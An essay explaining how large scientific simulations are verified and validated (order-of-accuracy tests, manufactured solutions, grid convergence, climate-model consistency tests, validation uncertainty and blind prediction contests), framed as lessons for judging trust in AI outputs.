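# How Large Scientific Simulations Are Verified and Validated, and What This Offers for Trusting AI Outputs

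## Why no one can check a large simulation by hand

A computer simulation steps a mathematical model of a physical system forward to calculate quantities such as tomorrow's rainfall or the temperature inside a reactor. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists ran the first ones just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and most of the sciences have since adopted the method. Governments now rely on simulations to forecast the weather, project the climate and certify nuclear warheads that they are not allowed to test by detonation. The largest simulations take many billions of steps, which nobody reads through, so the people who use the results have had to find other reasons to believe them.

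### From an equation to a program

Take a steel bar one metre long, with one end in boiling water. Heat creeps along it from hot to cold, and physicists describe the process with an equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is the temperature, t is the time, x is the position along the bar, and α measures how quickly heat spreads in the material (about 0.000012 square metres per second for steel). In words, a point warms up when its surroundings are hotter on average, and the bigger the difference, the faster it warms.

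The equation holds at every point and every instant, which is infinitely many of both. A computer can only handle a finite list of numbers, so the programmer cuts the bar into cells (the grid), say a hundred of one centimetre each, and cuts time into steps of one second. At each step the program gives every cell a new temperature:

T_new = T + r (T_left − 2T + T_right), with r = αΔt/Δx² = 0.12

where Δt is the time step and Δx the width of a cell. A cell at 60 degrees, with neighbours at 80 and 50, goes to 60 + 0.12 × (80 − 120 + 50) = 61.2 degrees. The program does this for each cell, then moves on a second and does it again. Strictly speaking it never solves the original equation. It produces numbers that ought to lie close to the solution.

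The model still leaves out the heat that the sides of the bar lose to the air. Small eddies carry this heat away, and a one-centimetre grid cannot represent them, so the modeller adds a rough formula in which each cell loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. A single number, the heat-loss coefficient, represents the effect of all the eddies. Modellers call this a parametrization, and weather and climate models depend on parametrizations for clouds and much else. Unlike the heat equation, which comes from well-tested physics, the coefficient may come from fitting, habit or convenience.

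### Why nobody can follow the run

One simulated hour of the bar takes 3,600 steps of 100 cells each, or 360,000 updates. Someone doing one update by hand every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in about six weeks. Even a solid steel cube one metre on each side, with cells of the same width and only one number per cell, has a million cells and needs 3.6 billion updates, which would take the same person more than 1,100 years. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight. The time step must also shrink to a quarter to keep r the same, because this method becomes unstable when r is too large, so the total work grows 32-fold.

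Besides being long, a weather simulation combines separate pieces of program for clouds, currents, temperature and so on, which different specialists wrote, often years apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result depends on physical theory but also on approximations, coding tricks, fictions, the hardware and a lot of laborious tuning. Modellers sometimes choose their equations to cancel errors that the grid introduces. A reader who checked one component line by line could not tell from that component alone whether its errors matter.

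Some systems are also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they dominate the result. In the bar, an error of a hundredth of a degree in one cell fades as the heat spreads, but in the atmosphere such a small error can grow. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127, and the new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. So a person who somehow recomputed a month of simulated weather by hand, rounding a little differently, would get different weather even if neither calculation contained a mistake. Changing the computer or the compiler (the software that turns a program into machine instructions) can have the same effect.

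Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined what philosophers call epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the outcome. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to any human being or group of them.

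The weak spot in this definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that a scientist may well know how each step came out if a run is divided into a few large steps, but that if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He discusses a revised definition by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a simulation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow, since people may also fail to understand *why* a result came out as it did. But the narrow definition seems to be the one that matters for deciding whether to trust a number.

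Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, rejects this whole diagnosis and blames bad software engineering. That is a fair explanation for the tangle of components, but it doesn't explain why the steel cube simulation can't be checked by hand. A tidy program for the cube fits on a page and still takes 3.6 billion updates to run.

### The engineers' vocabulary

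Because engineers can't check a large simulation by hand, they break the question "is this result right?" into smaller questions they can answer. A committee of the US National Academies set out the usual terms for these questions in 2012, and each has a plain meaning when applied to the bar.

Suppose somebody wants to grip the bar thirty centimetres from the hot end after an hour. The temperature at that spot is the *quantity of interest*, the output on which a decision depends. The committee wants it named first, because a model can predict one quantity accurately and another poorly. An engineer may know the average stress in a part much better than the maximum stress, and the part usually breaks where the stress is highest.

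*Code verification* tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, regardless of how well those equations describe reality. If the programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, running the program on a problem with a known answer should expose the mistake. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in one run, such as how far off the temperature at the grip is because the cells are a centimetre wide instead of a millimetre. Both are mathematical checks that can be done without a real bar.

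*Validation* requires an actual bar. Someone heats it, fixes thermometers to it, and compares the readings with the model's results to determine how accurate the model is for a stated use. A two-degree error hardly matters for deciding whether to wear gloves, but it may matter a great deal for designing a thermostat.

*Calibration*, or tuning, means adjusting a model's uncertain parameters, here the heat-loss coefficient, until the results fit known data. People confuse it with validation because both produce a plot of a curve running through measured points, but fitting the data used for tuning does not test the model. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, observed that most researchers studying vibrating structures called tuning "model validation".

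*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far off the result could be, given uncertain inputs, numerical error and a flawed model. It turns "39 degrees" into something like "probably between 35 and 43".

The last two terms describe where the evidence applies. The *validation domain* is the range of conditions in which people have compared the model with measurements, and the *application domain* is the range in which they use it. If all the tests used boiling water and the bar then goes into a furnace at 600 degrees, the application lies outside the validation domain. The model may be badly wrong there, because hot steel conducts heat less well and glows, radiating strongly, and neither effect is large at 100 degrees. Oberkampf and colleagues thought that in most engineering design the validation domain covers the whole application domain. For a new car's crash behaviour, or a probe entering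 another planet's atmosphere, it covers part of it. For many of the systems where failure would be worst, the two domains do not overlap at all, because nobody can run an experiment under closely related conditions.

The National Academies committee noted that a complex problem has so many parameters that virtually any new case lies outside the region the measurements enclose. Engineers can say that a bar at 90 degrees falls between bars measured at 80 and 100, but they can rarely place a new case between measured ones when it has hundreds of parameters.

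Weather services use "verification" to mean scoring their forecasts against what happened, which in engineering terms is a form of validation. From here on, *forecast verification* refers to this scoring, and "verification" alone always concerns the mathematics. Verification and validation are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy swaps the two terms in one sentence, after defining both correctly.

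### The argument that validation is impossible

In the early 1990s, when the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, modellers described their simulations of such sites as verified and validated. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that simulations of natural systems can be neither verified nor validated, though they used both words in a stricter sense than engineers do.

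They began by arguing that to verify a claim is to establish that it is true, and that people can do this only in a closed system, where nothing left out of the premises can affect the conclusion. Proofs in logic and mathematics qualify, and an algorithm inside a simulation may too.

The inputs to a model of a natural system are incomplete. Hydrologists, for example, measure how easily water passes through rock in a few places, on a scale much smaller than the model's cells, and drilling enough holes to know it everywhere could change the rock. Averaging over a cell loses the detail inside it. The measurements also depend on assumptions about instruments and chemistry. Every simulation therefore depends on extra assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses.

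These assumptions make a comparison with data inconclusive whether or not the model fits. If the model and the measurements disagree, there is often no simple way to find the faulty assumption, and modellers typically adjust the model until it fits. If they agree, a different model might have agreed equally well. In the bar example, the settled temperatures depend only on the ratio of heat loss to conductivity, so a model with both numbers twice too large still matches every thermometer. It also doubles the heat that the boiling water has to supply, but the thermometers on the bar can't detect that error. Errors can also cancel in this way without anyone noticing. Concluding that a model is correct because it matches the data, as a correct model would, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

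Oreskes and colleagues argued that tuning a model on half the data and testing it on the other half usually fails to provide an independent test. The test usually goes badly, the modellers tune again, and the second half becomes part of the calibration. A good fit to the past also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because conditions may change. They cited a review of five studies in which hydrologists had checked a model's predictions years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. They concluded that observations can at most *confirm* a model, always partially and by degrees, and added that the same was no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models.

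The logic is sound, but as the paper itself acknowledges, it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it cannot by itself show which simulations to distrust. Oberkampf and colleagues agreed that nobody can prove a complex program free of errors or a physical model correct, but said that engineers need only a statistically meaningful comparison with experiment, not "absolute truth". The five failed predictions seem more useful than the logic because they are evidence, though from a small sample, that a good match with past data can be very weak support for a model's predictions.

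### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that testing whether a model is true is usually misguided, because its makers deliberately simplified it and know from the start that it isn't true. People can instead test whether it is adequate for a stated purpose.

She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve it. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise in the sea that a hurricane brings. It is adequate in the second sense if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it in their usual way, would very likely be right about whether the water will pass a danger level within 48 hours. Adequacy in this sense depends on the users, their methods and their circumstances as well as the model, so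 an accurate model that is too slow for the forecasters is inadequate.

People can sometimes test directly whether a model is adequate for a purpose, by using it for that purpose in a sample of cases and counting the successes. For a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor, this would mean waiting for real accidents, so evaluators test it indirectly, perhaps on how some other substance spread somewhere else. If that substance spread over flat ground and the reactor stands among hills, a good result gives only weak support for using the model at the reactor.

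In this reply, Parker concedes that models are false in known ways and that success at one task may be little evidence of success at another. She adds that evaluators will sometimes remain highly uncertain whether a model is adequate for anything they care about, which she calls "an unfortunate epistemic reality". In such cases she advises using the model for a less demanding purpose, such as showing what could happen rather than what will. Someone still has to choose the purpose. When the Yucca Mountain modellers proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, Oreskes and colleagues asked whether the regulations were adequate.

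Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how human beings can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) connects this problem with the opacity of AI, and notes that physicists went on using Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by random sampling, even when these were inscrutable in practice. This does not show that the physicists were right to do so. Simulations also usually start from theories that scientists already had reason to believe, whereas people often turn to machine learning where no such theory is available. People can still investigate what evidence would justify relying on results they cannot follow, and whether they can have the same evidence for the outputs of an AI.

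The last sentence before the heading "Adequate for what?" was garbled. It should read: "The five failed predictions matter more because they are evidence, though from a small sample, that a good match with past data can be worth very little."

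## Testing the code against problems with known answers

A program with a mistake in it can still agree with an experiment. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, describes how a developer can compare one overall number, such as the total heat flow, with measurements at a few settings, find good agreement and declare the model valid. But the developer has tested the model plus an unknown error, and another team that programs the same model correctly then gets different results. Roache reports that fluid dynamicists have had this trouble with turbulence models, partly because of coding errors and partly because of incomplete documentation. Engineers therefore try to test the code on problems with known exact answers before they compare it with any experiment.

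### How fast the error shrinks

One comparison with a known answer reveals little, because a program that works on a grid is always slightly wrong. If the bar program is off by 0.04 degrees, the width of the cells may explain all of that or only part of it. The useful evidence is how the error changes as the cells get smaller. For a correct program and fine enough cells, mathematicians can predict this:

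E ≈ C hᵖ

Here E is the error, h is the cell width, C is a constant that depends on the problem, and p is the *order of accuracy*. The bar program has order 2. Its formula for the curvature of the temperature, (T_left − 2T + T_right)/Δx², has an error roughly proportional to Δx². The time step adds an error proportional to Δt, but Δt is itself proportional to Δx² if r stays the same. So halving the cell width should cut the total error to a quarter.

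Now suppose the programmer makes a mistake at the hot end. The boiling water touches the outer edge of the first cell, but the program holds the *centre* of that cell at 100 degrees. The simulated bar is in effect half a cell too short, and this error shrinks only in proportion to h. The errors might look like this:

| Cell width | Correct program | Faulty boundary |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.04 | 0.04 |
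| h/2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| h/4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The observed order is the logarithm of the ratio between successive errors, divided by the logarithm of the refinement ratio. For the correct program that is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and for the faulty one ln 2 / ln 2 = 1. The two programs are equally accurate on the coarsest grid, and the faulty program's error of 0.01 on the finest looks respectable, so an engineer who tested on only one grid could easily pass both. A cruder mistake, such as a wrong value for the conductivity, would give errors something like 0.34, 0.31 and 0.3025, which level off above zero.

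According to Roache, analysts new to the order-of-accuracy test doubt that it can detect subtle errors, and those who still dislike it later usually find it too sensitive. A crude approximation at one boundary point may reduce the entire solution to first-order accuracy while barely changing the size of the error. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks the test as the most rigorous of four checks. The other three, from weakest to strongest, are asking an expert whether the output looks right, measuring the error once, and checking that the error shrinks at all.

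### Making up the answer first

The order test needs an exact answer, but exact answers are mostly limited to simple problems, which don't test every part of the program. For example, when a fluid lies between two plates and one plate slides, the fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the still plate to the moving one. The term for internal friction depends on the curvature of that line, which is zero, so a wrong coefficient in that term would not change the result. Roache complains that some early claims of accuracy for commercial fluid codes were based on problems like this.

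The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids the shortage by working backwards. The tester invents an answer and then alters the equation until the answer fits it. Roache's own example is a travelling sine wave, and a version of it will do for the bar:

T*(x, t) = 50 + sin(x − t)

This is a ripple one degree high that moves along the bar at a constant speed. No steel bar behaves like this, and the formula does not satisfy the heat equation. Its rate of change in time is −cos(x − t) and its curvature is −sin(x − t), so the two sides of the equation differ by

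Q(x, t) = −cos(x − t) + α sin(x − t)

The tester adds this difference, called the source term, to the right-hand side:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x² + Q

Q acts like a row of small heaters and coolers inside the bar that make its temperature follow the ripple, so the ripple is now the exact solution. The program adds Δt × Q to each cell's update. The run starts from 50 + sin x, and the tester sets the two ends to the ripple's values at each moment.

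With α = 1, cells 0.1 wide and r = 0.12 as before, the time step is 0.0012. A cell at x = 0.5 starts at 50.4794255, and the program's first step takes it to 50.4783729. The formula gives 50.4783721, a difference of less than a millionth of a degree. The tester continues the run to a fixed time, records the largest error, repeats the run with cells half and then a quarter as wide, and checks that the error falls fourfold each time.

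The tester works out Q on paper, using calculus. The program is given only Q, the starting values and the conditions at the two ends, and must compute the ripple in between by arithmetic on the grid. A program that mishandles conduction will produce a different result, so the test can expose errors even though, as Roache admits, starting with the answer sounds circular.

The invented answer has to exercise every term in the equation. The example sets α to 1 because with the real α of steel, 0.000012, the conduction part of Q would be about 80,000 times smaller than the other part, and a mistake in the conduction formula would barely show. In two dimensions, a function of x plus a function of y is a poor choice, because any term that mixes the two directions then vanishes. The answer doesn't have to be realistic, and Roache thinks realism can even do harm, because realistic solutions often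 exercise some terms only weakly.

Roache and Steinberg published the first systematic account of the method of manufactured solutions in 1984. They applied it to about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, which Roache says nobody could have checked by reading. Roy describes a later test of two gas flow programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. One program converged to the expected second-order accuracy. The other seemed to be approaching an order slightly above 2, and a finer grid might have resolved the discrepancy. Some developers now use the method routinely, as PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions* documents for a program that simulates deformation of the Earth's crust.

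### Planting faults on purpose

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, ran a blind trial at Sandia to see whether these tests find mistakes. Knupp secretly put faults into a full fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then tested the altered versions. One of the 21 cases was a placebo with no fault, and in several others the problem, such as a wrong time step, lay outside the solution itself. By Roache's account, Salari found all ten coding errors that would affect accuracy, along with several less serious ones.

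The faults that escaped did not change the order of accuracy. The method cannot detect a mistake that slows the program without changing its answer, and Roy adds that it generally misses faults that make a program prone to crash. These gaps are tolerable if the concern is whether to believe a number. But ten out of ten is a small sample, and each fault was introduced separately into a program already known to be free of faults, whereas a new program may contain many at once.

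Such tests have also found faults that nobody planted. Pautz (2001), in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, found and corrected several coding mistakes in Attila, a Los Alamos program that calculates how radiation travels through matter. Roache says that some were in the routines that read the input and others in the treatment of boundaries. Pautz also expected third-order convergence throughout, based on earlier one-dimensional theory, but got only second order for some quantities, and in that case the expectation was wrong. When a program and the theory disagree, somebody still has to find out which one to correct.

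Other researchers have planted faults in larger numbers, making many copies of a program with one small mistake in each. Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, found that a few well-designed tests can detect many such faults, and that tightening the error a tester will accept often helps more than adding tests. In the boundary example, a tester who accepts any error below 0.05 passes both programs on all three grids, but one who expects 0.0025 on the finest grid will notice an error of 0.01. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, which repeats part of Hook's analysis, cautions that some mistakes produce no error in the output, or too little to notice.

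Roache holds that code verification, unlike most testing, can be finished, because a program either is second-order accurate or it isn't. After a convincing demonstration, he argues, simpler tests add almost nothing. This seems right for one fixed set of options. But large programs let users choose among many boundary conditions, materials and numerical methods, and even ten independent on-off switches make 1,024 combinations. The tests can also contain mistakes. Roache mentions a team whose algebra software wrote the constants in the source term with too few digits, which spoiled their first results. William Rider, another specialist, told him that the method puts a large burden on developers and that source terms are difficult and error-prone. Roache accepts the burden but thinks the traditional methods are more error-prone.

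The work this takes may explain why many programs are not verified. Roache reports that Roy concluded in 2015 that users generally should not assume a commercial, open-source or government code has been verified, although the main techniques had existed for decades. In *Testing Scientific Software*, a review of 62 studies, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) note that scientists have had to retract publications because of software faults.

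### Estimating the error when nobody knows the answer

A verified program can still give a poor result on a coarse grid, and for a real problem there is no exact answer to compare it with. Solution verification estimates the error from the runs themselves. Suppose a second-order program gives 10.40 for the quantity of interest, and 10.10 after the engineer halves the cells. The coarse run should have four times the error of the fine one, so the gap of 0.30 between them is three times the fine run's error. That error is therefore about 0.10, and the exact solution of the equations is about 10.00. In general,

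f_exact ≈ f_fine + (f_fine − f_coarse) / (Rᵖ − 1)

where R is the refinement ratio, here 2. This is *Richardson extrapolation*. L. F. Richardson used it in 1910 to improve his hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam.

Engineers often report the difference between results on two grids as the error, which can be very misleading. Roy calculates that a 5% difference implies an error of 0.71% for a third-order program when the cell size is halved, but 9.1% for a first-order program when the cell size is reduced by a factor of 1.5.

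The extrapolated value is itself only an estimate, and the true one may lie on either side of it. Roy reckons that a band around the fine result, just wide enough to reach the estimate, has about an even chance of containing the true value. In 1994 Roache proposed widening the band by a safety factor F, and called the result the *grid convergence index*:

GCI = F × |f_coarse − f_fine| / (|f_fine| × (Rᵖ − 1))

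Roache recommends F = 3 when there are only two grids. In the example this gives an error band of 3.0%, or 10.10 ± 0.30. With a third grid, the engineer can calculate the order instead of assuming it. If a run on a still coarser grid gives 11.60, the differences between successive runs are 1.20 and 0.30. Their ratio is four, which confirms second-order convergence. Roache then allows F = 1.25, and the band narrows to about ± 0.13. If the third run gives 11.00 instead, the ratio is two, so the program is converging at first order and the extrapolated answer moves from 10.00 to 9.80.

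The safety factors come from experience, and when Roy wrote, specialists still disagreed about which value would give 95% confidence. He cites two studies of fluid-flow problems in which a factor of 1.25 worked well. The first used at least sixteen grids for each case, and the factor worked well on the finer ones.

All of this depends on the cells being small enough for the simple formula E ≈ C hᵖ to hold. Roy warns that outside that range of cell sizes, the error estimate may be practically random and no safety factor is sure to be large enough. In *Verification*, a later encyclopedia entry, Roy calls the range extremely difficult to reach in complex applications. In three dimensions, halving the cell width twice gives three grids, the finest with 64 times as many cells as the coarsest. An engineer whose main run already uses the computer's full capacity can only add coarser grids, which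 may be too coarse to show the expected order.

Shock waves cause a different problem because the formula assumes a smooth solution, and pressure jumps almost instantly across a shock. Friction spreads the jump over a tiny distance, which usually takes too much computation to resolve. If engineers leave friction out of the equations, the jump becomes a true discontinuity, and Roy cites work suggesting that accuracy then falls to first order whatever the method's nominal order. Turbulence models also cause difficulty because they contain abrupt switches and strongly nonlinear terms. Roy and a colleague simulated the heating of a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound on three grids. The estimated error fell from as much as 8% on the coarsest grid to around 0.5% on the finest, and it shrank at the expected rate everywhere except where the flow turned turbulent.

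The National Research Council's chapter *Verification* (2012) found that mathematicians could put tight upper and lower bounds on the numerical error for linear elliptic equations, a relatively simple class that includes the equations for steady heat flow. They lacked comparable bounds for nonlinear problems and for problems that couple several kinds of physics. Most of the simulations that governments rely on involve such problems.

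### Climate models, where runs diverge

Some parts of climate models can pass the tests above. Roache reports that the developers of PISM, an ice-sheet program widely used by climate modellers, test it against manufactured solutions every day. But a whole climate model has no known answer, and its developers keep changing it, so they often ask the narrower question of whether the model still produces the same climate after a change that shouldn't matter.

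The Community Earth System Model, which the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) leads, had about one and a half million lines of code in 2015. Two runs with identical settings on the same machine should match to the last digit, but a new machine or compiler makes them diverge. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how NCAR used to check results from a new machine. Staff typically simulated 400 years of climate on it, compared the results with a run from a trusted machine, and gave them to a senior climate scientist for approval. This method took a lot of computing time and relied largely on expert judgment, which Roy ranks as the weakest check.

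An earlier shortcut, from 1997, compared the growth of rounding differences over a few days with that of a small deliberate disturbance. It stopped working when new parametrizations in the atmosphere model amplified small differences so much that runs exceeded the test's limits within a few time steps.

Baker and colleagues used the divergence as a standard for comparison. On a trusted machine, they ran the model 151 times for one simulated year, changing only the starting air temperatures, by random amounts of around 10⁻¹⁴. For each run, they calculated yearly global averages of 120 atmospheric variables. The runs had different weather but came from the same model, so the spread in these averages shows how much they vary by chance.

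If the team checked the 120 variables one at a time, with a limit of two standard deviations, five or six would fail on average by chance. Many variables also rise and fall together, so one deviation could count several times. The team therefore used principal component analysis, which recombines the variables into new ones that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. This requires more runs than variables, so the ensemble has 151 runs. To test a new machine or compiler, a developer makes several one-year runs and compares their scores on the new variables with the ensemble's spread. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the team can set limits that give a chosen rate of false alarms. A one-year run takes a couple of hours on fewer than a thousand processor cores.

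The test has detected real faults. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* reports that it picked up the effects of compiler bugs and of errors in the physics modules. Baker and colleagues also used it to detect errors that came from the ice component, although the test examines only the atmosphere. It does not locate the fault, which may be anywhere in the code, the compiler or the machine. Milroy and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, showed that developers can apply a version of the test after only nine steps of the atmosphere model. This takes much less computing time, though a fault in a slow process would presumably appear only in a longer run. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, extended the approach to a second atmosphere model, MPAS.

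A pass means the new runs are statistically indistinguishable from those of the trusted version. If the trusted version had a mistake, all 151 runs contain it, and a new machine that reproduces the mistake will pass. Correcting the mistake could make the model fail. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than an order test, which compares the program with an exact answer. Baker and colleagues say that they test neither the underlying numerical methods nor the model's agreement with the real climate.

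Manufactured solutions and grid studies can't test agreement with the real world either. If someone deletes the term for heat loss to the air from the bar program, the program can still converge at second order, reproduce the travelling ripple and have a grid convergence index well under 1%. But it will predict a bar that is too hot, and finding that error requires measuring the temperature of a real bar.

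## Validation experiments and blind predictions

A careless experiment on a real bar can make a good model look bad. Suppose the modeller sets the bar's hot end to 100 degrees because it sits in boiling water, but the experimenter works in Albuquerque, about 1,600 metres above sea level, where water boils at about 95. The simulated bar will be too hot near that end, and somebody may raise the heat-loss coefficient to compensate instead of correcting the input. The coefficient will then be wrong in every later use.

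### Experiments designed to test a model

Oberkampf and colleagues regard the validation experiment as a new type of experiment. Scientists usually do experiments to understand a physical process or build a mathematical model of it, and engineers do them to find out whether a product works. A validation experiment measures how accurately a program predicts a process. The modeller therefore needs details that someone trying to understand the process might not record, such as the exact dimensions, the properties of the particular piece of steel tested, and the room temperature.

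Researchers at Sandia developed guidelines for validation experiments during a wind-tunnel programme. Modellers and experimenters should design the experiment together and be candid about the weaknesses of their methods, but obtain their results independently. They should run the simulation beforehand to decide where to put the instruments, such as places where the result depends heavily on an uncertain parameter. They should measure overall quantities, such as the total heat flow, and then more demanding local ones, because errors in different places can cancel in a total. They should also estimate both the random scatter between repeats and any systematic error, such as a thermometer that always reads a degree high.

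Measurements used for validation must not depend on the program being tested. In some shock-wave experiments, researchers measure pressure, density and velocity, then use a simulation to infer the temperature. Oberkampf and colleagues accept this method for scientific discovery but not for validating the temperature, because checking a simulation against the inferred value would partly compare the simulation with itself.

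Engineers can't measure everything inside a working missile, so they test in tiers. For the heat shield of a hypersonic cruise missile, the bottom tier includes separate tests of smooth airflow over a simple body and heat conduction through a material. The next tier combines airflow with ablation, the wearing away of the heated surface. The higher tiers are the real heat shield, the airframe and finally the complete missile.

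Engineers can usually get high-quality measurements in the lower two tiers, but a true validation experiment on a whole complex system is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Oberkampf and colleagues also concede that the tiers rest on "linear-system thinking", the belief that confidence in the parts adds up to confidence in the whole. A model of turbulence and a model of combustion may each pass their own tests but fail when combined, because the flame alters the turbulence that feeds it.

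### What a difference of five can mean

Once the measurements are in, engineers often plot them beside the simulated values and call the agreement "good". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers offers something more exact in its standard V&V 20. Suppose a simulation predicts that a metal bracket will break at a load of 105 kilonewtons, and a real one breaks at 100. The comparison error is the simulation result minus the data:

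E = S − D = 105 − 100 = 5

The model may not be responsible for all of this. The simulated value contains the model's error, the numerical error from the grid and the error from wrong inputs, such as the bracket's thickness. The measured value contains a measurement error. Subtracting one from the other gives

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The engineer wants δ_model but knows only E and the likely size of the other three errors. If these are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. With standard uncertainties of 1 for the numerical error, 3 for the inputs and 2 for the measurement,

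u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²) = √(1 + 9 + 4) ≈ 3.7

The model's error is therefore 5 ± 3.7, or between about 1.3 and 8.7. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true error lies in this range. For 95% confidence, the engineer doubles the uncertainty and gets a range of −2.5 to 12.5. So the model probably overestimates the breaking load, but its error could be zero and is unlikely to be above 13. The model might be accurate enough for a bracket that will never carry more than 50 kilonewtons, but not for one that will carry 95.

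The inputs contribute most of the uncertainty, so the engineer should measure the bracket more carefully before changing the model. If that cut the input uncertainty from 3 to 1 and E stayed at 5, u_val would fall to 2.4. The 95% range would then start just above zero, and the model would almost certainly be at fault.

Under this formula, a bad experiment makes a model harder to fault. If the measurement uncertainty were 10, u_val would rise to 10.5 and a difference of 5 would look negligible. Oberkampf and colleagues say that large uncertainties allow only weak conclusions, and that nobody should draw any conclusion from a simulation without an estimate of its grid error. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, also object to treating numerical errors as random and summing their squares,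 because a coarse grid tends to push the answer consistently in one direction. Adding the numerical uncertainty in full, instead of squaring it with the others, raises the total in the original example from 3.7 to 4.6.

### Why a blind prediction counts for more

In a blind test, modellers commit to an answer before they see the measurements. This matters because they can reasonably choose among many combinations of grid, material properties and correction formulas. Suppose each combination has a one-in-five chance of producing a result within the measured range. A blind modeller has to pick one combination, so has a 20% chance of success. A modeller who knows the answer and tries ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one that fits, if their chances are independent, and can defend it afterwards as good judgment.

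Oberkampf and colleagues write that "predictive accuracy is gold" and consider agreement found after the test much less valuable, though they admit they can't quantify the difference. Blind contests between many teams have the further advantage that the organisers publish the failures too.

### Nineteen programs and one wind turbine

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a wind turbine ten metres across in a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames centre in California. Outdoors, the wind changes too fast for anyone to know exactly what reaches the blades. In the tunnel, the airspeed typically stayed within 0.1 metres per second of the chosen value, and blade pressures measured a week apart were nearly identical.

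NREL (2000) invited modellers to predict the results first blind, from the tunnel conditions and the turbine's properties, and then in a second, calibrated phase. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) reports on the blind phase, in which 30 experts from 18 organisations used 19 modelling tools. NREL asked them to predict 20 cases.

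The easiest case was a steady wind of 7 metres per second blowing straight at the rotor. Even here, the predicted power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value, and the predicted bending force on the blades from 85% to 150%. At higher wind speeds the blades stall, which means the air no longer follows their surface, and the predicted power ranged from 30% to 275% of the measured value. Measurement error is unlikely to explain these differences, because the measurements often lay near the average of the predictions.

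All entrants received the same description of the turbine, which included several sets of wind-tunnel data for the shape of the blade's cross-section. Each entrant chose which sets to use and how to correct them for a rotating blade, so the contest tested the modellers as well as their programs. That seems fair, because a turbine designer also relies on both a program and the person who runs it.

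Some entrants got the total right by luck. They predicted too much force on the inner part of the blade and too little on the outer part, and the errors cancelled. A designer who trusted such a result would strengthen the wrong parts of the blade.

One program that calculated the airflow in three dimensions did far better than the rest, even in deep stall. It predicted the forces along the whole blade, which is hard to do by chance, though the best of 19 tools was bound to look good. The program took days of computer time per case and could not handle wind from an angle, and its user reported poor results with some other blade shapes.

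Aircraft engineers also hold open contests, in which the measurements may already be available. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has run workshops on predicting aircraft drag since 2001. The first Aeroelastic Prediction Workshop, in April 2012, covered unsteady airflow and how structures respond to it. Schuster, Heeg and colleagues report in *Analysis of Test Case Computations and Experiments* that the organisers chose three test shapes from existing wind-tunnel data. Such a contest can show how much the results of different programs vary on the same problem. A close match with the data is weaker evidence than it would have been in the NREL contest, because entrants may have already seen the measurements.

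### Three rounds of breaking metal

Sandia has run a series of blind contests on how metal tears. In the first, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted the path of a crack through a stainless steel plate with a slot and several holes. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues report in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that the real plates cracked along two different paths, because the machinists had drilled some of the holes slightly out of place.

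For the second round, in 2014, the organisers measured the test pieces and gave the entrants the dimensions. *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) describes a titanium alloy sheet with two slots and three holes, which three laboratories pulled apart at two speeds, one a thousand times the other. Fourteen teams received data from simpler tests on the same sheet and had about five months to make their predictions. To keep everyone blind to the results, Sandia issued the challenge before testing the challenge pieces.

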